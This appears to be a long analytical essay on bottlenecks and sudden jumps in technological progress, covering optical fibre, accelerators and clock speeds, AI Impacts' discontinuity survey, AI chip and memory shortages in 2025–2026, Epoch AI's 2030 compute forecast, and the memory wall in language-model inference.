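The missile was about 35 times as fast as the earlier record, while Alcock and Brown's aeroplane was only four times as fast as the liners. The two discontinuities are still of similar size when measured in years of progress at the earlier rate, because aeroplanes had been improving much faster than ships. At the liners' rate of improvement, the missile's gain would have represented more than 40,000 years of progress.

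Neither aeroplanes nor rockets had stalled before these jumps. Grace notes that rockets would not have produced a jump in 1957 if they had improved only as fast as aeroplanes. A threshold produces a large jump when a new technology is improving much faster than the established one and the threshold keeps it out until it is far ahead.

### Late steps in optical fibre

Optical fibre, which carries information as pulses of light through a thin strand of glass, is one of the clearest examples of a stall followed by a burst of progress. Engineers measure a fibre's performance by its bandwidth-distance product, which is the number of bits it carries per second times the distance the signal can travel before equipment has to restore it. Laboratory records for this product roughly doubled every year from 1975 to 2000.

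Fibre was itself held back by poor glass. The laser provided a suitable light source in 1960, but the fibres of that decade lost 90% of the light within a few metres. In 1970 researchers at the glass company Corning made fibre clear enough to be promising for communication, and in the same year two groups demonstrated small semiconductor lasers that worked continuously at room temperature. Commercial systems followed in 1980. Progress in the bandwidth-distance product across all communication technologies has been faster since about 1977, but according to AI Impacts, whose data go back to 1840, the change involved no jump of more than ten years' progress at the previous rate.

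Several generations of equipment together produced the steady doubling after 1975. Each generation improved quickly at first and then slowed as it approached the limits of its design, so its progress followed an S-shaped curve.

The first three generations of fibre-optic systems differed mainly in the wavelength of light they used. The first used 850 nanometres and sent 45 million bits a second over about 10 kilometres. The second moved to 1,300 nanometres, where glass absorbs less light, and by 1987 commercial systems sent up to 1.7 billion bits a second over about 50 kilometres. The third used 1,550 nanometres, where glass is clearest, and reached the market in 1990. Engineers could not reduce the loss further by changing the wavelength again, because the remaining loss came mostly from the way glass itself scatters light. Over 100 kilometres, even the best fibre lost 99% of the signal.

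AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* observes that most of these transitions between generations of fibre-optic technology needed one significant change, while the step from the third generation to the fourth needed three. Engineers had to amplify light inside the fibre, correct the spreading of pulses, and send many wavelengths at once. These changes depended on one another. An amplifier strengthens a weak pulse but does not sharpen a blurred one, so blurring got worse as the distance between full restorations grew. Without amplifiers that could boost many wavelengths together, each extra wavelength would have needed its own restoring equipment at every station.

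The transition came later than the trend implied, and growth was then faster than usual. By 1996 three research groups had sent more than a trillion bits a second through one fibre, about 400 times the capacity of six years earlier. Doubling every year would have produced a 64-fold increase. Chraplyvy and Tkach (1998) wrote *Terabit/Second Transmission Experiments* to explain this acceleration while it was still under way. According to AI Impacts, the burst returned the bandwidth-distance product to its previous trend, which then continued for at least another decade. It finds no discontinuity in this record, where ten years of progress, at one doubling a year, would be a 1,024-fold gain.

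The fourth generation also halted work on an alternative, the more sensitive receivers that laboratories around the world were developing during the 1980s. The fibre amplifier of 1989 made them unnecessary for the time being. Engineers returned to the idea after 2000, when they needed to fit more data into each wavelength. By then, demand had collapsed with the end of the telecommunications boom in 2000, and manufacturers had found no buyers for systems that could carry a trillion bits a second.

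### Successive designs for particle accelerators

Particle accelerators, which drive protons or electrons to high speeds so that physicists can study their collisions, have a similar history. Symmetry's *Livingston plot* reports that the physicist M. Stanley Livingston found in a 1954 book that record energies rose tenfold every six years. Panofsky, writing later as director of the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, estimated that collision energy had increased tenfold about every seven years since the early 1930s. He added that every technology eventually saturates and a new idea then takes over. AI Impacts identifies three S-curves in the record, from about 1930 to 1945, 1945 to 1970 and 1970 to 2010.

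The early cyclotron shows how a design can reach its limit. It drives particles around a spiral with an electric field that alternates at a fixed rate. As the particles approach the speed of light, they gain so much energy that they behave as if they were heavier. They then take longer to complete each turn and arrive too late for the next push. A larger cyclotron does not solve this. In the mid-1940s, physicists found that they could adjust the timing of the field, and that particles arriving slightly early or late would then drift back into step. *Particle accelerators* (Rossi, 2019) lists this "phase stability" among the breakthroughs behind the growth of accelerators, along with stronger focusing of the beam, colliding beams and superconducting magnets.

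Colliding beams used energy much more efficiently. When a fast proton hits one at rest, most of the energy carries the debris forward. A proton with 1,000 billion electronvolts (GeV) striking a stationary proton leaves only about 43 GeV for creating new particles. If two such protons collide head-on, the full 2,000 GeV is available.

The first proton collider, which CERN started in 1971, reached collision energies of about 60 GeV, roughly five times the previous record. That is about five years of progress at Panofsky's rate, which gives a 27-fold increase in ten years. A gain of more than 40-fold would have exceeded ten years of progress, but it requires beams of far higher energy than the first collider's 30 GeV or so. The larger gains came gradually as physicists built bigger colliders. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in particle accelerator performance* (2019) treats the whole record as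 a single exponential and finds no discontinuity of more than ten years in particle energy or collision energy.

Progress in both accelerators and fibre stalled at times, but this hardly affected the long-run trend. Researchers in both fields were already working on the next design as the current one approached its limit. The pause in fibre lasted longer because the next design needed three advances, any of which could have delayed it.

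### Processor clock speeds

Computer designers worked around the limit on processor clock speeds, rather than removing it, by finding another way to use the resources behind it. Clock speed is the number of basic steps, or cycles, a processor completes each second. It rose about 30% a year for 33 years, from 0.74 million cycles a second in Intel's first microprocessor in 1971 to 3.8 billion in its fastest Pentium 4 in 2004. At that rate, processors would have passed 600 billion cycles a second by 2024, but the fastest desktop processors that year ran at about 6 billion.

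Heat was the reason. The power P that a transistor uses when it switches depends on its capacitance C (how much charge it takes to operate), the voltage V and the frequency f:

$$P \propto C V^2 f$$

For decades, each new manufacturing process shrank the width of a transistor to about 0.7 times its former size. Capacitance and voltage shrank by the same factor, while frequency rose about 1.4-fold. Together, these changes halved the power per transistor. Each transistor also took up half the area, so a square millimetre of chip produced no more heat than before. The engineer Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described this relationship in 1974.

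In the early 2000s, designers could no longer reduce the voltage much, because transistors at very low voltages leak current even when switched off. If clock speeds had kept rising at constant voltage, each new generation of transistors would have used the same power per transistor in half the area. The heat per square millimetre would have doubled with every generation and soon overheated the chip.

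Transistors continued to shrink, however, and designers had a growing overhang of transistors that they could not use to raise clock speeds. They used the extra transistors to put several processors, called cores, on one chip. Intel and AMD both introduced desktop chips with two cores in 2005. In a simplified model, if voltage can fall in proportion to frequency, power varies with the cube of the frequency. A core at 80% of full speed then uses 0.8³, or about half, of the full power, so two such cores use about as much power as one fast core and can do 1.6 times as much work.

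That gain requires a program whose work can be divided. Under Amdahl's law, a program gains nothing from the two slower cores if only 40% of its running time can be split between them, and a program that cannot be divided at all runs 20% slower. For some software, the slowdown in progress therefore lasted, while graphics and scientific simulation continued to speed up. Graphics chips took the approach further by using thousands of simple arithmetic units, which later suited AI.

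Whether computing stalled in the mid-2000s depends on the metric. Clock speed stalled because of heat, and no burst of catch-up gains has followed in the two decades since. The number of transistors on a chip kept rising, and so did the total arithmetic it could perform, because designers had found a substitute for higher clock speed.

### How often large jumps occur

Individual cases cannot show how common these patterns are. AI Impacts' survey of discontinuities is the broadest attempt to count sudden advances. AI Impacts found candidates through its researchers' own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from others, including some who responded to a bounty, and then looked for data on suitable metrics. The project's main page lists 38 trends in about 21 areas, though Grace gives the number of trends as 37 in one place and 38 in another.

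The ten events that each produced a clear advance of more than a century were:

| Event | Metric |
|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message |
| SS Great Eastern, mid-nineteenth century | Size of ships |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message |
| Paris Gun, First World War | Altitude |
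| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing |
| George Washington Bridge | Length of span |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per weight |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature |

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, included at least one such jump. In an average trend, large and clear jumps accounted for 14% of total progress, though they occurred only about once in a thousand years. Jumps this rare can contribute that much because a single one can be enormous. For example, explosives went from about 0.5 to 2 times the strength of TNT over a thousand years, and then nuclear weapons reached about 4,500 times.

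These rates do not apply to technology in general, because the researchers looked for trends that were likely to contain jumps. Suppose 1,000 technologies have usable records and 50 of them, or 5%, contain a large jump. Because the jumps are famous, a search might find 12 of those 50 but only 26 of the other 950. Jumps would then appear in 12 of the 38 trends found, or 32%, more than six times the true rate. AI Impacts therefore describes its figures as a loose upper bound for similar technologies.

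The bound is loose because some errors work in the other direction. AI Impacts studied some trends only over limited periods and may have missed jumps outside them. Grace also reports that the team found many discontinuities where it had not been looking, which suggests that the selection was less effective than intended. The ten events are also not fully independent, since four of them come from three metrics of speed across the Atlantic, where new forms of transport had only slow ships to beat.

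The survey counts jumps whatever their cause, which is a more serious limitation for the study of bottlenecks. The 1919 flight and the 1957 missile fit the pattern in which one capability could not advance until another did. Nuclear weapons also involve a threshold, since a chain reaction needs a minimum mass of material. Several of the other events look more like unusual decisions. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it ran at a loss, and on many measures nobody built a larger one for forty years. The Paris Gun fired a shell 25 miles into the air but sacrificed much accuracy and payload to do so. Grace suspects that such a gun had been possible for some time and that nobody had thought it worth building.

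The second telegraph cable is a closer example of a stall followed by relief. The first cable failed after about a month in 1858, and messages went by ship again for eight years. Most of the delay came from a lack of support for another attempt, so money and confidence were scarcer than technical knowledge. Even while it worked, the first cable was an advance only for short messages, because it took 16 hours to send 98 words. A message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

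Discontinuities were much more common in metrics that did not measure a product's main purpose. AI Impacts classed 16 of its trends as product features, such as the size of a ship or the firing rate of a gun, and these averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends. Six trends measured something close to a product's main purpose, such as the amount of cotton cleaned per day, and none had a discontinuity of more than a century. One possible reason is that many people already work on what customers care about most, which leaves fewer easy gains for a single inventor. In image recognition, one of the survey's two AI trends, AlexNet was only a few years ahead of earlier progress in 2012.

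In 14 trends, discontinuities came with sharp changes in growth rate, and these changes may be more informative than the jumps themselves. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the discovery of YBa2Cu3O7 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Book production in Western Europe doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years afterwards. Jumps and changes in growth rate inevitably overlap to some extent, because a trend that suddenly steepens will often produce a point far above the old line. Still, an advance that opens up a new method often leaves many further improvements to make.

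The survey gives little evidence that large jumps usually follow long stalls. AI Impacts later searched several hundred graphs, mainly for bursts after externally imposed pauses, and found that discontinuities were more likely to follow accelerating growth than a pause. Optical fibre came closest to the expected pattern of a steady trend, a pause and a rapid return, but its pause had an internal technical cause.

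## Chip production and its successive shortages

An AI accelerator combines a processor, several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and a package that joins them, and each chip's design fixes how much of each it needs. If these fixed proportions alone determined output, a shortage of any part would stop growth, and ending the shortage would cause a burst of growth. Chip production is a useful test of whether this happens, because the input in shortest supply has changed since 2024 from packaging to memory.

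### From silicon wafer to powered data centre

Production starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon on which a factory prints many processors at once. The leading AI chips of 2025 used manufacturing processes the industry calls 3 to 5 nanometres. The Taiwanese company TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity for making such advanced processors. It makes the processors roughly 16 weeks before the finished accelerators ship, according to Epoch AI.

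Three companies make HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. They build each stack from chips of DRAM, the memory that ordinary computers also use. TSMC then places processors and HBM side by side on a thin layer of silicon with dense wiring. This step is called advanced packaging, and TSMC's version is CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). It is needed because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between processor and memory. Packaging happens about eight weeks before shipment, so the HBM must arrive by then.

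The accelerator then needs a data centre with electricity and cooling. The whole site draws about twice as much power as its AI chips alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*.

| Step | Main suppliers | Timing | Time needed to add supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | TSMC | About 16 weeks before shipment | Over three years for a new factory |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | At least 8 weeks before shipment | Two to more than three years for a new factory |
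| Packaging | TSMC | About 8 weeks before shipment | Capacity more than doubled during 2024 |
| Powered data centre | Cloud companies, electricity suppliers | After shipment | Under two years for a gas or solar plant, about ten for a transmission line |

Making a chip takes months, but building the factory for it takes years. High prices can therefore redistribute existing supply quickly but add to it only slowly.

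### How scarce each part was in 2025

Epoch AI estimates that the chip designers Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM supply in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. It estimated how many chips each company sold, mostly from revenue and prices, and added unsold and half-finished stock at Nvidia and AMD. It then multiplied the total for each chip model by the logic, HBM and packaging that model uses, and divided the results by world supply during the months when manufacturers were working on the 2025 chips.

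The difference between 90% and 12% suggests that HBM and CoWoS limited production more than logic did. An AI company that needed more logic could outbid the makers of phone and computer chips. Hardly anyone else was using HBM or CoWoS, so growth in their supply to AI companies depended on new capacity.

Several inputs to this estimate are uncertain. TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, and Epoch AI had to estimate the size of some processors and the proportion made without defects. To see how much such errors could matter, Epoch ran 10,000 simulations, each with different plausible values. Epoch reports about a 5% chance that the modelled demand for HBM in 2025 exceeds the entire world supply, which is impossible. The exact HBM share is therefore doubtful, but no plausible error would close the gap between HBM and logic.

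Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) places the packaging shortage in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four designers were using nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. The date when one shortage gave way to the next is approximate, because Epoch trusts its annual figures more than its quarterly ones. TSMC was already expanding its packaging capacity, from 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 35,000 to 40,000 at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. Using the midpoints of these ranges, capacity grew 2.6-fold in 2024 and 1.9-fold in 2025. The four designers' share of that capacity then fell to roughly 80 to 85%, somewhat below the figure in Epoch's other estimate.

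HBM became the scarcest component during 2025, and by the second half of the year the four designers were using nearly all of it. As in the cotton industry, relieving one shortage worsened the next, because more packaging capacity meant more accelerators, and each new accelerator also held more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200. Demand rose so fast that supply stayed tight even after American export controls had shut out Chinese buyers.

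Costs changed in the same way. The four designers spent about $22 billion on chip components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Epoch AI estimates that memory made up 52% of component costs in early 2024 and 63% in late 2025. If only the price of memory is uncertain, the ranges are 48 to 56% and 60 to 67%. These don't overlap, so the rise is probably real. The ranges do overlap if Epoch's estimates for every component are wrong at once.

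### The memory shortage of 2026

In 2026 the shortage spread from HBM to ordinary DRAM, because the same companies make both from the same kind of wafer. The newest version, HBM4, needs roughly three times as much wafer capacity as ordinary DRAM, according to the brokerage KB Securities (Kim, 2026, *AI spending surge could trigger unprecedented memory chip shortage, KB Securities warns*). HBM needs more capacity because its chips are larger and manufacturers also have to stack and test them, according to the research firm TechInsights (박, 2026, *AI가 바꾼 공식…"메모리 공급난, 몇 분기로 안 끝난다*).

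Suppose a factory processes 100 wafers a day and moves 30 of them from ordinary DRAM to HBM. Those 30 wafers now yield only as much memory as 10 did before. The factory's total memory output falls by a fifth, although it still processes 100 wafers a day.

Demand for ordinary DRAM was rising at the same time. AI agents run many conventional programs, which need general-purpose processors with their own memory. The market research firm Counterpoint reports that AI data centres used to have about four graphics chips for each general-purpose processor and now have about two. Each general-purpose processor in Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems has up to 1.5 terabytes of DRAM, almost three times as much as in the previous generation.

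Contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose 45 to 50% in the last quarter of 2025, and the research firm TrendForce forecast a further 90 to 95% rise in the next, according to Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026). TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year* reports that a common 16-gigabit chip cost $8.70 in October 2025 and $48 in September 2026.

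Counterpoint's most widely quoted figures for DRAM in the third quarter of 2026 are a 369% rise in revenue and a 4% rise in shipments. ITHome's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元，同比大增 369% 实现超级周期* (2026) compares revenue with the same quarter of 2025 but shipments with the previous quarter, so the 4% figure does not measure how much shipments grew over the year.

The revenue figure is well supported. TrendForce's *Global DRAM Revenue Jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025) gives $41.4 billion for the third quarter of 2025. UDN's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%* (2026) reports TrendForce's total for the same quarter of 2026 as over $192.6 billion, an increase of 365%. Most of the increase came from higher prices. Even if shipments had grown 30% over the year, the average price would have had to rise about 3.6-fold to produce Counterpoint's figure.

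AI companies got their memory partly by taking supply from other buyers. Shipments of phones and personal computers fell by about 20%, and Samsung's phone and network division made a loss while the company as a whole reported record profits. AI can expand by paying enough to draw supply from other uses, as the cotton industry did with hand weavers, but only while other users still have a large share. CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* cites a projection that data centres would take roughly 70% of the world's memory output in 2026.

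ICT Business' *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26* (2026) reports that HBM was cheaper in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, because older versions were losing value and HBM4 was late. Counterpoint later saw the price of HBM4 heading toward $4 a gigabit, while the average for all DRAM was $1.90. But if HBM4 takes three times as much wafer capacity per gigabit as ordinary DRAM, a manufacturer earns only as much per wafer from HBM4 at $4 as from ordinary DRAM at $1.33. Unless the price of HBM rises further, manufacturers have a reason to move wafers back to ordinary memory. AI companies may therefore have to pay more for HBM even if its supply improves.

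### Why new memory factories come slowly

A new memory factory costs $15 billion to $20 billion and usually takes several years to start production. CIGI's *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone* estimates that building and equipping one takes two years or more, and TechInsights estimates that an expansion takes over three. Samsung and SK Hynix plan to build four more factories in south-western Korea for 800 trillion won, but the government's target allows up to five years just to prepare the industrial site.

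Most forecasts put the end of the shortage in 2028. SK Hynix's new plants are unlikely to help before late 2027, according to CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*. Counterpoint expects the main new factories to start production in 2028, and UBS has moved its forecast for the end of the DRAM shortage to the second quarter of that year. Price rises have slowed since early 2026. TrendForce forecast that contract prices for ordinary DRAM would rise 10 to 15% in the last quarter of 2026, with the increase limited partly by long-term contracts that cap the price of nearly half of all purchases. It expected prices to rise faster again in early 2027.

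Manufacturers hesitate to build more because earlier booms ended badly. OhmyNews' *'삼전닉스' 고점은 어디일까* counts four booms since 1993. In each, rising prices led to heavy investment, then a glut and a collapse in prices, all within three or four years. High prices give every company the same reason to build, but none knows how much capacity its rivals will have added by the time its own factory opens.

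Long-term contracts reduce this risk. SK Hynix has signed agreements with 14 large customers for at least half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028, according to UA.News' *Global NAND revenue rose 23% in Q3 2026*. But a factory that opens in 2028 has to sell memory for many years after those contracts' 2027–2028 period. Investors also seem doubtful. In September 2026, shares in Samsung and SK Hynix were 38% below their three-month peaks and traded at only about three times the next year's expected earnings. KB Securities considered this excessive, though a brokerage has an interest in selling shares.

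The high price of memory can slow AI even when memory is available, because it uses up money that companies would otherwise spend on other equipment. KB Securities forecasts that the large cloud companies will invest $1.3 trillion in AI infrastructure in 2027, up 60% from 2026. It expects memory's share to rise from 40% to 57%. Spending on memory would rise from about $325 billion to $741 billion, while spending on everything else would rise from about $490 billion to $560 billion, only 15% more. If the forecast is right, most of the additional money will go to three memory companies, and much of it will pay for higher prices.

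### Growth in computing power during the shortages

Epoch AI's figures show no jump in chip sales after the packaging shortage. A jump should have appeared by mid-2025, since chips ship only about eight weeks after packaging. The computing power sold each quarter rose roughly sixfold in 2023, following the release of ChatGPT, and has since grown about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch found some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

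*Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) gave an earlier estimate that total capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. That period includes the surge of 2023, so the lower recent figure does not prove that the memory shortage slowed growth. Packaging and HBM were already in short supply during the surge.

OpenAI, a large buyer, shows a similar pattern. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity, measured in H100-equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total speed), was about 103,000 at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Capacity grew 3.7-fold in 2024 and 4.4-fold in 2025, so growth was slightly faster in 2025, when HBM was scarce. This may only mean that OpenAI secured a larger share of the supply.

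A short stall might not show up in the sales data. Epoch AI often has to spread a company's sales evenly over a financial quarter or half-year, which would smooth out a dip of a few weeks. Most of its estimates also have 90% intervals that span about a factor of two. A year-long stall, or a sudden doubling of the whole industry's output, would be much easier to see.

Packaging limited chip production but did not stop its growth, because packaging capacity was also growing quickly, rising 1.9-fold in 2025. If computing power rose 2.5-fold, each packaged wafer must have provided about 1.3 times as much of it as a year earlier, which better chip designs can explain. The packaging shortage also eased gradually, and memory soon became scarce, so two of the conditions for a burst were missing.

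An individual supplier's output can still jump suddenly. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU accelerators, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of computing power in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The industry as a whole takes about nine months to double its quarterly sales. Broadcom shipped about 65% more chips, and the rest of the increase came from a move to a more powerful model. This happened in the middle of the memory shortage, so the end of a shortage is not needed to explain it.

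Growth was steady despite the shortages, but it might have been well above 2.5-fold a year with ample packaging and memory. Some of SK Hynix's customers reportedly offered to pay for its production lines, a clear sign that they wanted more than they could get. The sales data rule out a long halt, but they cannot be used to measure how many more chips companies would have bought if more had been available.

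### Advanced logic and electricity as the next limits

Advanced logic could become scarce when AI chips need much more of it. Rubin uses TSMC's 3-nanometre process, and Epoch expects AI to take a growing share of the most advanced capacity. Money Morning's *The Chip Shortage Just Got a 2027 Date Stamp* (2026) reports that AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in October 2026 that her company needed more advanced wafers. This does not establish a general shortage, because it concerns a single company and comes from an investment site, which is a weak source.

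AI companies can put off this limit by outbidding other customers. A single buyer has taken most of a new process before, as Apple did in 2023 with around 90% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output. Suppose AI's use of advanced wafers doubles every year from its 12% share while total capacity grows 10% a year. AI would use about 22% of capacity after one year, 40% after two and 72% after three. In the fourth year it would need more wafers than the industry could make. Logic chips can therefore seem plentiful for several years and then become a hard limit within one or two.

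Electricity is a different kind of problem, because time is more of a constraint than money. According to a 2024 study by Epoch AI, a gas power plant without carbon capture costs about $900 per kilowatt, while the H100s that use a kilowatt cost about $17,000. Epoch AI expected power to become more expensive relative to chips as chips improved, but still to cost only about 40% as much as the chips in 2030.

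Gas and solar plants can be ready in under two years, but new power plants in the United States were waiting an average of five years for a grid connection. Transformers took up to two years to arrive, and transmission lines took about ten years to complete. Companies can avoid some of these delays by placing a data centre beside a power plant. Amazon arranged to buy up to 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant next to its site in Pennsylvania, but two utilities objected that the deal would let Amazon avoid paying its share of the grid's costs.

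A shortage of electricity is more likely than a shortage of memory to create an overhang. Nobody can finish an accelerator without memory, and TSMC can sell its logic wafers to other customers. But finished accelerators can pile up when electricity is short, and a new grid connection could then bring all of them into service at once. Epoch's sales data would not show this stockpile, because they count chips on delivery, whether or not they are running. The idle chips would lose value as newer ones came out, so their owners have a strong incentive to find power elsewhere.

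### Epoch AI's forecast for 2030

In its 2024 study, Epoch also concluded that training runs of up to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, about 10,000 times the computation it attributed to GPT-4. The forecast covered only technical feasibility, not whether anyone would pay for such a run.

Epoch calculated a separate range for each possible limit. Electricity allowed 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP, and chip production allowed 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰, so it expected power to be the first obstacle. Delays between successive steps of training would matter only at 3 × 10³⁰ or more. Data allowed 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³², a wide range that reflects great uncertainty about how much usable material exists.

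The target run would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. To estimate its power use, Epoch started from the training of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which needed 27 megawatts. The target run would be 5,000 times as large. Epoch expected chips to become four times as efficient and a less precise number format to double efficiency again. Training would also last three times as long, spreading the work over more time. Together, these changes reduce the power requirement 24-fold, to about 200 times Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

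Most of the quantities that can already be checked have grown at least as fast as Epoch assumed:

| Quantity | Assumption or projection in 2024 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| CoWoS wafers a month, end of 2024 | 33,000 to 35,000 | 35,000 to 40,000 |
| CoWoS wafers a month, end of 2025 | About 54,000, at 60% growth | 65,000 to 75,000 |
| Growth of the HBM market in 2025 | 60% a year, from SK Hynix | 94%, from $18 billion to $35 billion |
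| Power for AI data centres in the United States, end of 2025 | About 6.5 gigawatts | Roughly 7 gigawatts |

The last row is the least certain. Its projected value assumes steady growth from 3 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 30 gigawatts in 2030. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the world's AI chips at over 10 gigawatts in January 2026. Epoch estimates that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States. By July 2026 the worldwide figure had reached tens of gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Supply has so far kept up with the forecast, but the hardest part of the expansion is still to come.

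Chip production appears to be growing more than fast enough. Epoch assumed that a single developer could obtain at most about a fifth of all chips, so the world would need about 100 million H100-equivalents. The world had more than 15 million in January 2026. Even if growth slowed to 60% a year, far below the recent pace, the total would reach almost 100 million by January 2030.

Concentrating so much capacity on one training run is harder. In mid-2026 the largest known AI data centre had about 700,000 H100-equivalents and 1.1 gigawatts of power. According to Epoch AI, the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate it would reach 20 million H100-equivalents in the spring of 2029. Developers could also link several sites, as Google reportedly did to train Gemini Ultra. Either way, they would have to withhold those chips from paying customers for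 months.

The largest training run known in mid-2026 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI, and the target is 400 times as large. That run produced Grok 4, a model from July 2025. The computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with an uncertainty interval of four to six. At fivefold annual growth from July 2025, the largest run would reach the target in early 2029. If no run had exceeded Grok 4's by mid-2026, the same growth from then on would reach it in early 2030. If training runs grew only as fast as chip sales, 2.5-fold a year from mid-2025, they would reach it in early 2032.

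Training runs can grow faster than chip sales for a while because they use so few of the chips sold. By Epoch's ratio of chips to computation, a run the size of Grok 4's would occupy only about 50,000 H100-equivalents over the same period. The evidence so far supports the forecast that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP will be feasible by 2030. Whether anyone carries it out depends more on money. Epoch estimated in June 2026 that investment by five large technology companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year, after which they would have to borrow or draw on savings to keep expanding at the same pace.

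## Why processors wait for memory

An accelerator with plenty of power and work can still leave most of its processor idle, because memory often cannot deliver data as fast as the processor can use them. Wulf and McKee expected this problem in ordinary computers. Their argument starts from the average time a program needs to fetch a piece of data:

$$t_{\text{avg}} = p\,t_c + (1-p)\,t_m$$

Here t_c is the time to fetch from the cache (a small, fast memory close to the processor), t_m is the time to fetch from main memory, and p is the share of fetches that the cache can serve. If a cache fetch takes one processor cycle and p is 99%, the average fetch time reaches five cycles when main memory is about 400 times slower than the cache. At that point, the paper's example program hits the memory wall.

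TU Wien's *The Memory Wall Fallacy* fairly objects that p need not stay fixed, since better programs and caches can raise it. But a higher p only delays the problem. Cutting misses from 1% to 0.5% raises the tolerable ratio from 400 to about 800, and at Wulf and McKee's growth rates, faster processors would cancel that gain in 16 months.

Caches help less with large language models, because a cache helps only with data that fit in it and that the program uses repeatedly. A model's parameters can take up hundreds of gigabytes, while an H100 has only about a tenth of a gigabyte of fast memory on its processor.

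The gap between processor speed and memory bandwidth has kept growing. In *AI and Memory Wall*, Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that over two decades, the peak arithmetic speed of server hardware grew 3.0-fold every two years, while memory bandwidth grew 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips grew 1.4-fold. Over the whole period, arithmetic became about 60,000 times as fast, memory 100 times and links 30 times. To run at full speed, a processor now has to do about 600 times as much arithmetic with each byte it receives from memory as at the start of that period.

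Shorter number formats make arithmetic faster and may explain part of this gap, but the gap also appears when the format stays the same. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, report that Nvidia's chips became 80 times as fast at 64-bit arithmetic between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth grew 17-fold.

### The roofline formula

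Whether a program has to wait for memory depends on its arithmetic intensity, the number of FLOP it performs for each byte it moves from memory. Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2009), in *Roofline*, gave a formula for the highest speed that a program can reach:

$$\text{attainable speed} = \min(\text{peak FLOP per second},\ \text{bandwidth} \times \text{arithmetic intensity})$$

Attainable speed rises with intensity until the intensity equals the chip's peak speed divided by its bandwidth, and then levels off. Programs below that intensity are memory-bound, and those above it are compute-bound. This is the fixed-proportions function again, except that programmers can often raise a program's intensity so that it needs less bandwidth.

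Williams and colleagues compared two AMD processors that fit the same socket and have the same memory bandwidth. The newer one has slightly more than four times the peak speed, which moves the corner from about 1 FLOP per byte to 4.4. A program with an intensity of 1 runs no faster on the newer chip, and programs with intensities above 4.4 get the full fourfold speedup.

Gholami and colleagues showed the effect with two early language models of similar size. BERT-Base processes all the tokens of a text at once, while GPT-2 generates one token at a time. Both needed about the same amount of arithmetic for a text of a given length, but GPT-2 took much longer on an Intel server processor because it moved far more data. The test processed one text at a time, which is the least favourable case for GPT-2.

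### Producing text for one user and for many

Today's language models answer a prompt in two phases. The model first processes the whole prompt at once, so the chip can use each parameter on many tokens after reading it from memory. This phase is usually compute-bound. The model then writes its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it, and the chip has to read the parameters again for every token.

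A model with 100 billion one-byte parameters occupies 100 gigabytes. A chip that moves 8 terabytes a second can read all the parameters 80 times a second, once per token, so a single user gets at most 80 tokens a second. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a token requires 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP. If the chip performs 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, it could do the arithmetic for 25,000 tokens a second. At 80 tokens a second, it uses only about 0.3% of its arithmetic capacity.

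These figures are realistic. According to SemiAnalysis, Nvidia's GB200 has 8 terabytes a second of bandwidth, 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second of ordinary 8-bit arithmetic and 186 gigabytes of usable memory per chip. Nvidia's own table implies the same bandwidth but twice the arithmetic speed, probably because it assumes a mode in which the chip skips zeros.

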